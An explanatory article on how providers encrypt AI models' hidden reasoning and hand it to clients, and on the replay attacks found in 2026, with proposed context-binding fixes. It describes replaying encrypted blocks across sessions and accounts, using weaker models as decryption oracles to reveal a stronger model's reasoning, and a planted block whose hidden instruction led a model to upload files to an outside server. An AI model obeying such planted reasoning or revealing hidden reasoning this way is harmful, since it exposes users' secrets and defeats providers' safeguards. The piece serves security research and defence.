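# Protecting hidden model reasoning from leaks and replay: encryption, state handling and limits on context reuse

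## What is hidden reasoning, and why is it sent to the client in encrypted form?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It restates the question, tries an approach, checks the result and, if the approach fails, tries another. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Hidden reasoning is a chain of thought that a provider withholds from its customers, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do.

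The hidden reasoning behind a single response can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words), according to OpenAI. Even trivial requests trigger it. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a developer asks the model o4-mini for a joke. The model produces 148 tokens, including 128 reasoning tokens, and the customer pays for all 148.

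Customers can instead get a reasoning summary, a short account of the hidden text. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, a second model writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw text. Most of the newer Claude models don't return even the summary by default.

### Why providers hide it

The commercial reason for hiding reasoning is to hinder distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. Reasoning is useful for this because it includes the intermediate steps, which a student model can learn to imitate directly through ordinary training. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that gives some idea of the effect. Zhang's group put 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, and trained a separate model to reconstruct the reasoning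 from the visible answers and summaries. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the reconstructions. It scored 76.0% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone.

The figure comes from one small student model and one benchmark, and the reasoning was a reconstruction, so we can infer little from it about what a well-funded competitor would gain from the real text. The experiment also shows that hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence, because an ordinary customer can obtain the answers and summaries that Zhang's group used.

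Anthropic states in *Preserved thinking*, a support article about its API, that it encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation. It also argues that a model trained on stolen reasoning can gain capabilities without the safeguards that Anthropic built against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

A second concern is that the reasoning can contain hazardous content that the answer leaves out. Providers train their models to keep dangerous information out of answers, but they are wary of training the reasoning in the same way. Developers want to check the chain of thought for signs of trouble, which is harder if the model has learned to write harmless-looking reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated the concern with Claude Opus 4.8 and a question about car theft. The visible answer gave advice to manufacturers, while the reasoning they recovered named vulnerable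 makes and the weaknesses that thieves exploit. This is a single demonstration, and much about car theft is already public, but the same mechanism applies to other subjects.

Hidden reasoning can also contain private data, because a model reasons about whatever is in its context, including names, passwords and access keys. Panfilov and colleagues repeatedly found cases where a user asked the model to strip the secrets from a session before sharing it, and the model listed those secrets in its hidden reasoning in order to remove them. Encryption keeps a stranger from reading the list, but it also keeps the user from noticing that the list exists.

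### One request through a tool call

Tool calls make it a bad idea for the provider to hide the reasoning by sending only the answer and discarding the rest. In a tool call, the model outputs a request for the client (the customer's program that calls the provider's API, or programming interface) to do something, and generation pauses until the client returns the result.

Google's *Thought signatures* gives an example in which a user wants to know the status of flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, wants a taxi booked for two hours before departure. The client sends this request to the API with descriptions of two functions, one that checks flights and one that books taxis. The model cannot run either function itself, so it reasons, writes a call to the flight function and stops. The client runs the function, which returns a delay and a noon departure time, and sends that result to the API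 in a second request. The model then writes a call to the taxi function for 10 a.m. The client books the taxi and sends the result in a third request, after which the model writes its reply to the user.

The user sees one exchange, or turn, but the provider handles three separate requests, and the model keeps no memory between them. In the second request, the model can use only what is in that request's input. If the input contains only the user's words, the function call and the flight data, the reasoning that led to the call is lost and the model has to redo it.

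This hardly matters in the taxi example, since the user's instruction already contains the plan. It matters more in a long programming task, where the reasoning may be the only record of which explanations for a bug the model has already ruled out. Anthropic describes the model as pausing mid-response and continuing the same response once the result arrives, which is why its API requires the client to send the earlier reasoning back.

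OpenAI reports that returning the reasoning to the model improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, with the same prompt and set-up. This is the company's own figure, given without details, from the o3 and o4-mini generation of 2025. The gain is useful but modest, and it may well be different for current models, which work through much longer chains of tool calls.

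Providers have since moved towards keeping more of the reasoning. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models by default ignored reasoning from earlier turns once the user sent a new message. GPT-5.6 keeps it by default, and Anthropic's Opus models have kept the reasoning from all earlier turns since Opus 4.5. A long session can therefore include reasoning from its whole history, which the provider or the client has to store between requests.

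### Stateful and stateless APIs

In a stateful API, the provider stores the hidden reasoning. The client sends its new message and an identifier for the previous response, and the server looks up the rest. OpenAI's Responses API works this way by default, and OpenAI stores the response data for at least 30 days.

A stateless API keeps no conversation on the server, so the client stores the history and resends it with each request, including the user's messages, the model's answers, and the tool calls and their results. The client must also send back the model's earlier reasoning if the model is to see it. This way, the provider doesn't have to store and retrieve an enormous number of conversations. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 documentation that its block format was meant partly to maintain "our stateless APIs".

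Some customers need statelessness because their contracts provide for zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no prompts or responses after it has processed a request. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises this to eligible API customers, except for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it retains for review and reporting. OpenAI must approve the customer first, and its prompt cache, which saves the model from reprocessing the same text, may keep encrypted intermediate data on the machines for up to 24 hours. The main consequence of zero data retention is that the API treats every request from these customers as one it must not store, even if the client asks for storage.

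OpenAI gives the reasoning to the client in encrypted form. When the client sends it back, OpenAI decrypts it in memory without writing it to disk, uses it for the next response and discards it. The server immediately encrypts any new reasoning and returns that too. The encrypted package passed between client and server is called a reasoning block.

### How authenticated encryption works

The provider is handing a text to someone who must not read it, and who will later return it as the model's own work. Plain encryption takes care of the reading. It does not by itself reveal whether the client has meddled with the text in the meantime. Authenticated encryption does both jobs, and it takes four inputs:

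- the key *K*, a secret random number, which only the provider holds;
- the nonce *N*, a number used once, so that encrypting the same text twice gives two different results;
- the plaintext *P*, here the hidden reasoning;
- the associated data *A*, facts that stay unencrypted but that the algorithm ties to the text, such as a version number or a user identifier.

Two things come out, the ciphertext *C* and the authentication tag *T*:

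*Encrypt(K, N, A, P) → (C, T)*

The ciphertext is the scrambled reasoning. The tag is a short checksum that depends on the key, the nonce, the associated data and the ciphertext, so unlike an ordinary checksum, it can't be computed without the key. The nonce need not be secret and is normally sent with the block, but it must not repeat under the same key. In several common schemes, an attacker who has two ciphertexts made with the same key and nonce can combine them to cancel out the encryption, which reveals the difference between the two original texts.

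When the block comes back, the server runs the process in reverse:

*Decrypt(K, N, A, C, T) → P, or refusal*

The server recomputes the tag and compares it with the one in the block. If even one bit of the nonce, associated data, ciphertext or tag has changed, the tags will not match and the server rejects the block. A 128-bit tag has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, so an attacker has practically no chance of guessing the right one.

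The client therefore cannot read the reasoning or alter it undetected. However, the tag does not show that a genuine block is being used in the right place. A block that a client copied yesterday, or found in someone else's files, still has a valid tag. Submitting such a block again, unaltered, is a replay. In 2026, researchers found that providers accepted replayed blocks well outside the conversations that had produced them.

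Associated data can close much of this gap if the provider uses it properly. Suppose the server includes the account number in *A* when it encrypts a block. When the block comes back, the server recomputes the tag using the account number from the current request's login, so the tags do not match if a different account sent the block. If the server instead reads the account number from the block itself, the tags match whoever sends it, because nothing in the block has changed. The server would then have to compare that number with the login separately, and without that check the encryption would not stop another account from using the block.

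### The blocks of the three providers

All three providers document how a client should handle reasoning blocks, under three different names.

| Provider | Field that holds the encrypted reasoning | What the client can read beside it | What the client must do during a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `encrypted_content`, in a reasoning item of its own | A summary, on request | Return the reasoning items along with the tool result |
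| Anthropic | `signature`, in a thinking block | A summary or an empty field | Return every block complete and unmodified |
| Google | `thoughtSignature`, attached to a function call or a piece of text | The call or text itself | Return it in the same position |

In 2025, developers had to request the encrypted field in OpenAI's API. The API now includes it by default in stateless mode, so a program that logs API responses will collect reasoning blocks even if its developer doesn't know about them.

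Anthropic now describes the `signature` field as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, from which the server rebuilds the original. The name is misleading, because a digital signature proves where a text comes from and does not hide anything. The company's 2025 documentation described the field in roughly those terms, as a token that verifies that Claude wrote the block. If the summary field came back empty and the client writes its own text into it, the server ignores that text. A variant called `redacted_thinking`, for passages that Anthropic withholds on safety grounds, has no readable part. Clients have to return these blocks too.

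Google describes thought signatures more vaguely, as "encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process", which leaves open whether they contain the full text. For Gemini 3 models, the API rejects a request if a required signature is missing from the current turn. However, Google documents placeholder values that turn this check off for histories from another model, so the check looks more like a way to protect answer quality than a security measure.

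Panfilov and colleagues note that no provider had published a detailed description of its cryptography by July 2026. Much of what outsiders believe about it comes from *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), in which the cryptographer Matthew Green describes a weekend spent testing blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of his observations are solid. The blocks grow and shrink with the amount of reasoning, and the API returns an error if anyone changes the encrypted data, as expected with authenticated encryption.

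Green's diagram of OpenAI's block, which he calls "partly a guess", assumes that the company uses Fernet, an open format for encrypted tokens. A sample block in OpenAI's 2025 guide supports this assumption. Its first byte matches the marker for a Fernet token, and the next eight, read as a Fernet time stamp, give 11 May 2025, the same date as another sample response in the guide. The format affects the possible fixes because Fernet has no field for associated data. If OpenAI still uses Fernet, it would have to put a user identifier inside the encrypted text and check it separately, or change the format.

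Anthropic's block looked more complicated to Green. It has several opaque fields that authenticate one another, so a client cannot change a field or swap in one from another block. He found no signature among them. The nonces are 12 bytes long, which suggests GCM or ChaCha, two widely used schemes, and Green thinks they are "probably a bit too short". He does not explain why, but the usual worry is that a nonce will repeat by accident. If a provider picks 12-byte nonces at random and encrypts *n* blocks under one key, the chance that some nonce repeats is roughly *n*² / 2<sup>97</sup>. That is about 1 in 160,000 after a trillion blocks and 6% after a hundred trillion. Changing the key periodically solves this problem.

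### Secrecy, integrity and statelessness

Panfilov and colleagues identify three aims behind this design, which any fix must also meet. The first is secrecy: neither the client nor anyone else who obtains the block should be able to read the reasoning. The second is integrity, because a client that could rewrite the reasoning could insert its own thoughts into the model's context and steer what the model does next. The third is statelessness, which lets the provider continue a conversation without having stored it and which zero data retention depends on.

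A provider could achieve the first two aims with much less cryptography by keeping the reasoning on its own servers. The third aim is why the block is stored on the customer's disk. Panfilov and colleagues infer that client-side storage requires blocks to be portable, meaning that the API accepts them in other sessions, from other accounts and with other models. Portability lets a customer switch models halfway through a task, and lets the provider reroute a request, without losing the reasoning. But statelessness only requires that a block can return to the conversation it came from. They acknowledge that providers could have limited blocks to that, and that most chose broader compatibility because it was simpler. Without portability, developers would lose some convenience, but the provider could still achieve all three aims.

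## How could encrypted reasoning be replayed and read?

In May 2026, Matthew Green was setting up an AI agent to work with Claude when he got an error message about the signature in a thinking block. He wondered why anyone would protect a model's thoughts against tampering and, as he describes in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, spent about twenty hours finding out what the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs would accept.

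The servers rejected altered blocks but accepted old ones that he sent back unchanged, first out of order within a session, then in a different session, and then on a different account. OpenAI's API also accepted them when he switched to another OpenAI model. He writes that the Claude models "got fussy about this" but gives no details.

Because blocks worked across accounts, Green inferred that each provider probably encrypts every customer's reasoning with a single global key. If each account had its own key, a block sent from a different account would normally fail the tag check. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a block can carry an identifier for the key that encrypted it, and a server that looked up that key without checking which account it belonged to would also accept the block. Both designs allow replay, since neither ties a block to the account that sends it.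 The difference matters more to customers with zero data retention. Under a global key, as Green points out, everyone's reasoning depends on one secret that doesn't change often, so anyone who stole it could read any customer's blocks.

An accepted block may still have no effect, because the server could decrypt it and then drop it before the model runs. Most of Green's replays had no visible effect, but one with GPT-5.5 did. A session on one account had reasoned about a social security number. When Green replayed the block from that session in a new session on another account, the model produced the same number without being asked. The model is very unlikely to have guessed a nine-digit number, so it must have read the block.

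Green could not use this to steal secrets. When he told the model in the first session to withhold data from the user, it mostly still did so after the replay. He remained convinced that a method existed but said he could not prove it.

Green reported his findings to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and Green sent his scripts too late. Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications in replays, though it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought this was mostly a fine decision, but he still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts before somebody found a use for replaying them.

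Anthropic's reply was defensible on the evidence at the time, because Green had recovered only data he had put in himself. In early July, Panfilov and his colleagues showed that they could make a weaker model reveal a stronger model's reasoning.

### Three kinds of portability

Panfilov and colleagues distinguish three kinds of portability, each of which a provider can allow or forbid:

- With cross-session portability, a customer can reuse a block from an earlier conversation or put blocks in a different order.
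- With cross-user portability, a customer can use a block from somebody else's session.
- With cross-model portability, one model can use a block that another model from the same provider produced.

Cross-session portability makes it easier for developers to edit or shorten a conversation's history, and cross-model portability lets them switch models mid-task. Panfilov and colleagues give no comparable reason for cross-user portability, and say it is unclear why providers did not include a user or conversation identifier in the block.

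To check cross-model portability, they tested six models from each provider in pairs. They counted a pair as compatible if the receiving model responded to the block's content, which is a stricter test than the absence of an error message.

| Provider | Models tested | Compatibility in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Every model could use blocks from every other model, except that only Fable 5 could use blocks from Fable 5 |
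| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini | The three GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from all six; each older model could use only its own |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite | Every model could use blocks from every other model |

The results for Anthropic are hard to reconcile with Green's experience in May. Anthropic may have changed its rules in the meantime, or Green may have tested the models in a way that made them ignore the replayed reasoning, but his description is too brief to tell.

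Claude Fable 5 could use blocks from the other five models, but none of them could use its blocks. The paper does not explain how Anthropic enforced this exception, or why it did so for only one model. The exception shows that a provider can keep a model's reasoning away from the provider's weaker models without giving up client-side storage. The table covers only models, so it does not show whether Fable 5's blocks were tied to a user or a session.

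### Why the weakest model matters most

Once the server has decrypted a genuine block for the model, encryption no longer protects the text from a customer who can get the model to repeat it.

Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning, and they may also filter the requests and the answers. Smaller models, which providers optimise for cost and speed, often have weaker defences. If a small model accepts encrypted reasoning blocks from a large one, an attacker can send it the large model's block and ask it to copy out the contents.

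This can be put as a formula. Let *A(s)* be the set of models that accept blocks from model *s*, and let *p<sub>m</sub>* be the chance that model *m* reveals the text when an attacker asks for it. An attacker who can choose the model has a chance of success of

*P(s) = max p<sub>m</sub>, for all m in A(s)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Opus 4.8 reveals one reasoning block in a thousand and Haiku 4.5 reveals nine in ten. As long as Haiku accepts Opus's blocks, an attacker has a 90% chance of reading any one of them, and training Opus further won't reduce that chance. The provider has to train Haiku to refuse as well, or stop it from accepting Opus's blocks.

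Panfilov and colleagues call the weaker model a decryption oracle, the cryptographic term for a service that decrypts texts for an attacker without revealing the key. Anthropic's server decrypted any valid block that a customer sent, so nobody needed the key. Anthropic could therefore truthfully tell the press, as the Italian news site Assodigitale reported, that the research had not involved recovering encryption keys or gaining access to its infrastructure.

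The weaker models differed in how easily they could be made to reveal the reasoning. A single fixed request was enough for Haiku 4.5 in the main experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna required different requests for different blocks, repeated attempts and ways around OpenAI's safeguards against distillation. These safeguards did not prevent extraction, but they made it more laborious, which matters to anyone who wants reasoning in bulk.

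Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 blocks with Haiku would cost about $720 at standard prices, assuming 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per block. An attacker would also have to pay for the stronger model's original reasoning, unless the blocks came from published logs. In that case, a provider that monitored only its strongest model for suspicious requests would miss the extraction.

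### How close was the recovered text to the original?

A weak model that is asked to copy a long text might summarise it, stop early or make things up. To check for this, Panfilov and colleagues gave each source model 120 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and recovered the reasoning from the resulting blocks. They then compared two lengths:

*r = tokens in the recovered text / reasoning tokens reported by the API*

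The researchers treated the API's token count as exact because providers bill customers by it. Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so they fed the recovered text back to the model that had produced the block and used that model's token count.

In a summary for Snyk, a security company that took part in the study, Panfilov and colleagues report a median length ratio of 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the original length. They were also about five times as long as the reasoning summaries that providers show customers, so the weak models were not just expanding those summaries.

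However, a text of the right length can still contain the wrong words. The researchers acknowledge that they could not verify every token, because they had no original to compare the text with. Only the providers could do that. Some indirect evidence suggests that the content was also right. When the researchers decoded blocks from public logs, most of the private details they recovered also appeared in the visible part of the same log, which the weak model had apparently not seen. Green's social security number is further indirect evidence.

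The test also provides little evidence about very long reasoning, because the researchers limited generation to 12,000 tokens. Hidden reasoning can be several times that length, and a copying model has more opportunities to skip or change something in a longer text. Small errors would hardly matter for distillation, but a single wrong character would make a recovered password useless.

### What an attacker could do with the reasoning

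Panfilov and colleagues describe four harms:

- A competitor could collect a strong model's reasoning for distillation.
- A user could get hazardous information from the reasoning behind a harmless answer, as in the car-theft example.
- A stranger could recover passwords and personal data from blocks that other people had published in their session logs.
- An attacker could plant an instruction in a block, which the model would treat as its own earlier thought if a victim continued the session.

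Checking that a block belongs to the account that sends it would prevent the third and fourth harms in the form described here. It would not prevent the first two, because a competitor or a user looking for hazardous information can generate the blocks on their own account. Preventing those two harms requires limits on which sessions and models can use a block, or better defences in every model that can read it.

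The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already trained a model on stolen reasoning. They put the first 1% of Opus 4.8's recovered reasoning on a problem at the start of an open model's reasoning, then let the open model write the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. If the open model had learned from Claude, those few words might lead it to continue in Claude's style.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave answers more like Opus's when it received the opening of Opus's reasoning. The researchers measured how many words and short phrases its answers shared with the start of Opus's answer, using the closest match from batches of up to 100 attempts. The average overlap rose from 0.16 without the opening to 0.31 with it across 15 science and mathematics problems, and from 0.20 to 0.29 across 15 problems from other subjects. For Inkling, an open model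 from the American company Thinking Machines, the overlap barely changed in either group. Kimi K3's answers did not become significantly more like Inkling's when it received the opening of Inkling's reasoning, so the effect was not simply a tendency to imitate any text it was given.

Panfilov and colleagues call the findings "suggestive but inconclusive" and say the analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". The set of problems was small, and the recovered reasoning may have contained errors. Kimi K3 might also have picked up Claude's style from its visible answers, which anyone can collect without using reasoning blocks. The comparison therefore cannot show that Moonshot used hidden reasoning or that it obtained any by replay.

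OpenAI and Anthropic have since made more direct accusations. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI detected about 16,000 requests in July, from more than 4,000 users, that followed a pattern designed to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot were central to the effort. One method was to take encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to decrypt it. OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts succeeded and was unsure whether all the operators it saw were a single actor.

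Anthropic made a stronger accusation in a September report, also described by Tom's Hardware. It said that Moonshot had saved Claude's signatures and then got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning in new sessions. Outsiders can't check either company's logs, and both companies compete with Moonshot, which denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation. But if the companies' accounts are right, people were already trying to exploit replay within two months of Green's warning, while Panfilov's group was testing it.

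### Disclosure and repairs

Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw to the three providers in July, before publishing their paper in August. They also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, including some of the session logs that contained reasoning blocks. All three providers acknowledged the report, and this time they acted on it. The researchers state that by August 2026 the providers' mitigations prevented them from reproducing their main extraction results. On 11 August, Green added a note to his post saying that others had turned his idea into a working attack.

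The providers have published little about what they changed. In the Snyk summary, Panfilov and colleagues say the providers "largely" mitigated the vulnerability by checking blocks more strictly. Their example is including session information in a block's authentication, so that the block is valid only in the conversation, and for the model, that produced it. They do not say which provider does this. An outsider can see that a server rejects a replayed block, but may not be able to tell whether cryptography, a separate check or a filter is responsible.

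An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "begun building short-term mitigations for the replay behaviors", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. The phrase "short-term" suggests that Anthropic did not consider its first fixes permanent. Google and OpenAI did not comment to the press at the time.

OpenAI gave more detail on 30 September, when it disclosed the July campaign. It said it had closed a way for someone who already held another user's encrypted reasoning to replay it and recover the contents. It had also strengthened the protections between users, organisations and model families, and added checks that can withhold answers that seem to expose hidden reasoning. It still had to bring partner-hosted versions of its models up to the same standard. An attacker could look for the least protected service as well as the least protected model.

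According to Assodigitale, which names WIRED among its sources, Panfilov said that some reasoning could still be extracted after the August repairs and that removing the risk entirely would require a structural redesign of the APIs. The site paraphrases his remark and does not specify which providers or methods he meant. His remark is compatible with the paper, which reports only that the same attacks had stopped working. A model still has to read its earlier reasoning, so an attacker can always try to make the model reveal it.

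The security firm Xint soon found a gap in OpenAI's August mitigations. They prevented customers from replaying reasoning into other models but did not cover compaction, in which a model shortens a long conversation to save space. OpenAI's API returns the shortened version as another encrypted item. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, Xint found that hidden reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol could end up in this item and that older models could then reveal it. Compaction ran on the model that had produced the reasoning, so the new restriction did not block it.

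Xint found the flaw in August. OpenAI deployed a fix on 23 October and paid a $6,000 bounty, but it has not described the fix publicly. The lesson for providers is to apply the same restrictions to every encrypted item that may contain hidden reasoning, including summaries that a model writes later.

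## Can a reasoning block be tied to the user and conversation it came from?

Replay is possible because the authentication tag shows that a reasoning block is genuine, but not that it belongs in the conversation where it appears. In an appendix to their paper, Panfilov and colleagues propose to fix this with context binding, which would make a block valid only for the user, session and position in which the model produced it. They report no tests of the design.

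### The user identifier

A reasoning block is easier to tie to its user than to its conversation. The server takes the account's identifier from the login and uses it as associated data when it encrypts the block and again when it decrypts the returned block. The server doesn't have to store anything, and the check takes almost no time. Panfilov and colleagues describe this as the simplest and least resource-intensive of their fixes.

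The provider has to decide what counts as a user. If a company's employees take over tasks from each other, its blocks need to work for all of them, which is a reason to bind blocks to the organisation. However, a larger group means more people can use a leaked block. For several newer Claude models, Anthropic now checks which account a block came from, but it also accepts blocks from linked accounts, such as those under the same parent organisation.

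OpenAI seems to have had such a check before Green ran his tests. In a February incident report for LiteLLM, which spreads requests over several API keys, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) described how OpenAI's API rejected reasoning blocks if the next request used another organisation's key. According to the error message, the block's `organization_id` did not match. A user who switched from a ChatGPT login to an API key mid-session posted the same message on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Codex App*.

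The wording identifies the organisation as the field that didn't match, so the server must have read the organisation from the block and compared it with the login in a separate step. If the server had used the identifier from the login as associated data, the tag check would have failed without showing which field was wrong. The block in the forum post also starts with the characters of a Fernet token, and Fernet doesn't support associated data.

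This check is hard to reconcile with later events. Green replayed blocks between accounts in May, and Panfilov's group read GPT models' reasoning from strangers' public logs in July. Green's two accounts may have belonged to the same organisation, but the strangers' accounts were outside the organisation of Panfilov's group, so the check apparently missed some blocks or some routes into the API. A programmer can forget to add a separate comparison to one route. Making the identifier part of the associated data is much safer, because a server that omits it can't decrypt the block.

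Even a perfect user check would miss some replayed blocks, because an application that serves thousands of people through one API account is a single user to the provider. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green warns developers of such applications that a malicious user might insert a reasoning block into the chat, disguised as ordinary data. The user check would reject a block from the attacker's own API account, but it would accept one that the same application had produced for someone else.

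The larger gap is still distillation, because distillers use blocks from their own accounts.

### The hash chain

To deal with blocks that a customer moves between sessions, Panfilov and colleagues propose a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes long. The same text always gives the same value, and a change of one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same value. The proposed formula is

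*τ<sub>n+1</sub> = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(τ<sub>n</sub> ‖ salt<sub>2</sub>) ‖ salt<sub>1</sub>)*

where

- *H* is the hash function;
- *‖* joins two pieces of data end to end;
- *user_id* and *session_id* identify the account and the conversation;
- *τ<sub>n</sub>* is the reasoning in block *n*;
- *salt<sub>1</sub>* and *salt<sub>2</sub>* are extra values that go into the hash;
- *τ<sub>n+1</sub>* is the resulting hash, which the server puts in the associated data of the next block.

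The paper does not explain the salts. Salts usually prevent someone who has guessed a text from confirming the guess by hashing it. For this to work, the provider would have to keep the salts secret and still be able to reproduce them whenever a block comes back.

The formula also uses *τ* for two different things, a text on the right and a hash on the left. If it meant the hash in both places, no reasoning would ever enter the calculation, and the result would depend only on the identifiers, the salts, the starting value and the number of steps. It is clearer to write *r* for the reasoning and *c* for the hash:

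*c<sub>n+1</sub> = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(r<sub>n</sub> ‖ salt<sub>2</sub>) ‖ salt<sub>1</sub>)*

When the model writes its second piece of reasoning, the server hashes the first piece, adds the identifiers and hashes the result again to get *c*<sub>2</sub>. It then encrypts the second piece with *c*<sub>2</sub> as associated data. When the client returns both blocks, the server decrypts block 1, recalculates *c*<sub>2</sub> from its text and uses that to check block 2. If the client omits or replaces block 1, the server gets a different *c*<sub>2</sub> and the tag check on block 2 fails.

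The server has to decrypt the blocks in order, but this adds very little delay. Hashing even tens of thousands of tokens takes less than a millisecond on a modern processor, while generating them takes the model seconds or minutes.

However, the formula leaves out the visible conversation, so a client could return all its blocks in the right order but rewrite every message around them. This is a serious omission because Anthropic says users could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block. Elsewhere in the paper, Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the authentication also include the exact prompt and the preceding history. Anthropic's check covers the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages.

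### Four properties and a tree

Panfilov and colleagues list four properties that a practical scheme could have:

- Order: if block Y depends on block X, the server can verify that X came first.
- Full integrity: each block directly follows the one that preceded it originally, with nothing left out.
- Leak monitoring: the provider keeps comparing published or reported text with decoded reasoning, and flags the account if it finds a match.
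- Non-replayability: the server never accepts the same block twice, in the same session or any other.

Full integrity conflicts with compaction. If a client drops the first 50 of 200 blocks to save space, the server can no longer recalculate the hash for block 51. If each hash builds on the previous one, the server can't verify the later blocks either, unless the provider recomputes them all. Panfilov and colleagues therefore generally require only that blocks stay in order, and require full integrity only for unbroken stretches of blocks that survive compaction.

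They propose to do this with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which a single value at the top, the root, can confirm every item at the bottom. For three blocks, the server first calculates a hash of each encrypted block, *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub>, and then combines them:

*h<sub>12</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ h<sub>2</sub>)*

*root = H(h<sub>12</sub> ‖ h<sub>3</sub>)*

If the client later drops block 1, it only needs to keep the 32-byte hash *h*<sub>1</sub>. The server hashes blocks 2 and 3, combines the results with *h*<sub>1</sub> and compares the outcome with the root. If they match, blocks 2 and 3 are the original ones, in the original order, with nothing missing between them. Even in a session with 1,024 blocks, the server needs only ten other hashes, or 320 bytes, to confirm one block.

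In the proposal, the provider keeps the root, so it must store something for each compacted session. It could instead give the client the root in authenticated form, but then it could not tell whether the client had returned the latest root or an older one.

A provider that only needs to enforce order could number the blocks and require the numbers to increase. If the conversation forks, however, two different blocks can both be number 3, and a client could mix the branches. Anthropic's deployed check avoids this problem by including in each block a record of the one before it. Clients can remove blocks from the start of the history but not from the middle.

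Leak monitoring can identify leaked reasoning, but it does not affect which blocks the server accepts. To recognise leaked text, the provider needs a copy of the reasoning, a fingerprint of it, or the original block. It keeps no copies for customers with zero data retention. Monitoring also can't detect a leak that stays private, and a company that trains a model on stolen reasoning has no incentive to publish it.

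### One conversation, six requests

Suppose three requests in a customer's conversation with Opus 4.8 have produced three blocks. The table shows what happens when the customer's client sends different combinations of them. "Predecessor" means the hash chain, and "never used" means non-replayability taken literally. I assume the client can supply the old session identifier when it repeats the conversation.

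| What the client sends | User | Session | Predecessor | Never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 in an ordinary fourth request | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Block 2 alone, in a new session | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The whole conversation again, in order | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Blocks 2 and 3, after compaction has dropped the first turn | Pass | Pass | Fail for block 2, pass with a Merkle tree | Fail |
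| Blocks 1 and 2 with a different third request, as a fork | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 to a cheaper model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The chain detects a single block reused in a new session. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not detect a replay of the whole conversation, but they argue that it still makes extraction much harder, because the attacker needs the full session rather than one captured block.

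The chain offers less protection than that argument implies, because block 1 has no predecessor. If the customer had copied block 1 with the old session identifier, it would have passed all the checks except the last. A distiller who wants solutions to mathematics problems can ask each question in a new session, so that every session consists of a single block 1. The chain isn't much of an obstacle to strangers who find a published log either, because such logs often contain the whole session in order, though the user check would stop them.

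The chain is more useful against planted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues inserted a block from Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long recorded session with Opus 4.7. When the session continued, Opus followed the instruction hidden in the block and uploaded a file to an outside server after every change. The user check would catch a block planted by an outsider but might miss one planted by a colleague in the same organisation. The chain would catch the colleague's block because it was not made to follow the one before it. An attacker could get around this by producing the block as a genuine continuation of the same session, but the instruction that prompted it would then normally have to appear in the visible history, where the victim could find it. That holds only if the binding also covers the visible messages.

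The switch to a cheaper model succeeds because the formula does not include the model. Panfilov and colleagues deliberately left it out so that customers could change to a cheaper model mid-conversation. But in their experiments, the cheaper models were the ones that revealed the reasoning. In the main part of the paper, they suggest that the API reject blocks from any model version other than the one the customer is using, which would prevent both the extraction and the legitimate switch.

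A provider can compromise by writing the source model's name into the associated data and keeping a list of models that may read that model's blocks. If the list contains only models with equally strong defences, customers keep the reasoning when they move to a stronger model but lose it when they move to a weaker one. Anthropic's exception for Claude Fable 5 fits this pattern.

### Where the session identifier comes from

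The server gets the user identifier from the login, so a client can't fake it without somebody else's credentials. The server has no equally reliable source for the session identifier, because a stateless API keeps no record of which conversations exist and has to take the identifier from the request.

The provider can at least prevent clients from inventing identifiers by generating a random one at the start of a conversation, including it in the first block and reading it from there in later requests. The provider then knows that it issued the identifier and, if it also checks the user, that it issued it to this account. It can't tell whether the current request continues that conversation, because the client can attach old blocks to any messages at any time. It can only verify that all the blocks in a request come from the same session, which stops a client from mixing two sessions.

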